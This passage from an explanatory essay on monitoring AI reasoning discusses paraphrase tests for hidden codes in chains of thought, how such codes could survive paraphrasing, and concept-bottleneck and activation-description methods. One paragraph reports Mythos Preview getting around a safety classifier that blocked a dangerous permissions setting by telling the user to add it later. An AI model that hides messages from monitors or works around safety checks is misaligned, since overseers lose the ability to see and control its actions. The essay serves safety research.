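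Because the test is expensive, Anthropic ran it on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, saved after most of the reinforcement learning. Anthropic expects the final version to give similar results, since a code would probably develop gradually. When Anwar and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning.

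### What the paraphrase test can miss

A paraphrase may change the wording and still preserve the code. If the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the list format would still carry the same bit. The copy trained on paraphrases could then learn the code in its new form. Roger tried to prevent this by standardizing the style and adding randomness to the paraphrases, but acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the original pattern survived.

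Partial randomness may not be enough either. Suppose the paraphraser picks the list format at random a fifth of the time and otherwise keeps it. Half of the random picks match the original, so the bit flips only 10% of the time, and the channel can still carry 0.53 bits per list. If the model repeated the bit in three lists and took the majority, it would misread the bit only 2.8% of the time. Roger's multiplication by five assumes that a code loses value in proportion to the number of broken links, but a code that repeats bits could lose much less. Ordinary training would do little to favor repetition unless something regularly disturbed the text. But Anwar and colleagues point out that codes designed to survive paraphrasing already exist.

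The copies can also introduce error. A base model trained on several thousand examples may not learn a code that the original model developed over a much longer period. The test would then find no gap between the two copies, because neither would be using the code. Comparing the first copy with the original would help to detect this. If the copy did much worse, the original might be using something the copy had not learned, although a copy can also do worse for more ordinary reasons.

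The test can also give false alarms, because a paraphraser may drop a necessary step or write in a style that is harder for the base model to learn. In one experiment, Roger randomly deleted words from the training text. Deleting 5% of them lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, but accuracy fell no further with the original text than with the paraphrases. Damaged text was apparently hard to learn from whether or not it could have contained a code.

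A more direct test would paraphrase the text while the original model is still reasoning, so that it has to continue from the new wording. Roger tried this informally, but asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks cut its accuracy by 7% even without paraphrasing. Measuring the steganographic gap requires neither retraining nor interruption.

The choice of mathematics also limits what the test can show. Anthropic argues that hidden step-by-step reasoning should help more in mathematics than in most subjects, so a negative result there is encouraging for other subjects too. This argument is reasonable for codes that arise because they improve accuracy, but weaker for a strategic model, which would gain nothing by hiding its arithmetic and might need to send only a rare one-bit signal.

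Roger also mentions codes in the meaning of the text, which would survive paraphrasing because paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning. For example, a model might choose which of two correct examples to discuss first as a signal. Roger guesses that current models do little of this. In its review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it recommended deeper investigation of obfuscated misaligned reasoning.

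Newer models also have more control over what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Such control would help a model leave things out and might also help it use a code, so the negative results for earlier models may not apply to newer ones.

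The published evidence supports a bypass better than a hidden code. Models can do some useful work without informative text, they increasingly solve hard problems that way, and one model mentioned its shortcuts less often after a penalty. The paraphrase tests found no sign that a code contributes much to accuracy in mathematics, but they don't rule out that a model could send a short or rare message.

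### Language models with concept layers

Another approach is to build named concepts into the language model itself, as Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Their text classifiers turn a passage into scores for a list of concepts, and a linear head computes the class from those scores. This is an ordinary concept bottleneck with text as its input. Because the scores are real numbers, they can leak information in the same ways as the soft concept values in bird classifiers.

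Text generation is harder to restrict to a short list of named concepts. If the concepts are four topics and exactly one applies, they can carry at most 2 bits, while choosing one of 100,000 tokens can take up to 16.6 bits. The text generator that Sun and colleagues built therefore has a second group of unnamed values and computes the next token from both groups. Most of the information about the wording has to travel through the unnamed values, bypassing the named concepts.

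Without further training, the unnamed values could also hold the topic, and changing the named concept would then have little effect. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a classifier to predict the named concept from the unnamed values, and train the unnamed values to make that classifier fail. Like the localization condition for benign leakage, this training is meant to keep each concept's contribution in the part that a person can change. Sun and colleagues also check whether changing a named concept steers the generated text toward it.

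The steering check tests interventions, so it does not measure leakage. One classifier's failure is also only limited evidence that the unnamed values no longer contain information about the topic.

### Putting activations into words or concepts

Other methods leave the model unchanged and describe its activations, the internal values it computes for each token. Because activations reflect computation that never appears in the text, these methods could help a monitor detect a bypass. Anthropic used two of them to study Mythos Preview. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, and people or models label the features based on the texts that activate them. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to summarize the content of the activation at one token.

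In one session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it when starting the program. While it wrote this plan, features related to evasion and secrecy were active, although the text did not mention concealment. The verbalizer's summaries described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as reflecting that the model was getting around a check, not that it judged doing so to be wrong. A monitor who saw only the feature labels might easily have inferred such a judgment.

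Neither method puts a bottleneck in the path of the model's decision. The model continues from its original activations, so its answer stays the same even if the description is wrong or incomplete. Anthropic warns that verbalizers may invent details the activations do not contain. If a verbalizer consistently mentions a concept, especially at several tokens, Anthropic regards this as solid evidence that the activations represent it. Repetition helps rule out random inventions, but it does not show how much the descriptions leave out.

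In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues put a bottleneck inside the explainer. An encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder has to use this list to answer questions about the model's behavior. All the information the decoder gets from the activations therefore passes through the list, but the studied model's behavior does not depend on the list.

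There are about 2¹⁹⁶ possible lists of 16 concepts chosen from 32,768, so even a short list can carry about 196 bits. Training rewards the encoder and decoder together for accurate predictions, much as joint training does in a concept model, so the decoder may learn to use information in the list that the concepts' descriptions omit. Huang and colleagues report that the descriptions fit the concepts better when the system has more training data. Their score reflects how well a description predicts when its concept is active, but it does not measure what the decoder learns from combinations of concepts, where a code like the XOR example could remain.

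The comparison of two heads suggests a test for such a code. A designer could give the written descriptions of the 16 concepts to a language model that had never trained with the encoder, and ask it the same questions as the original decoder. If the decoder answered many more questions correctly, it might be using information in the list that a person reading the descriptions would not get.
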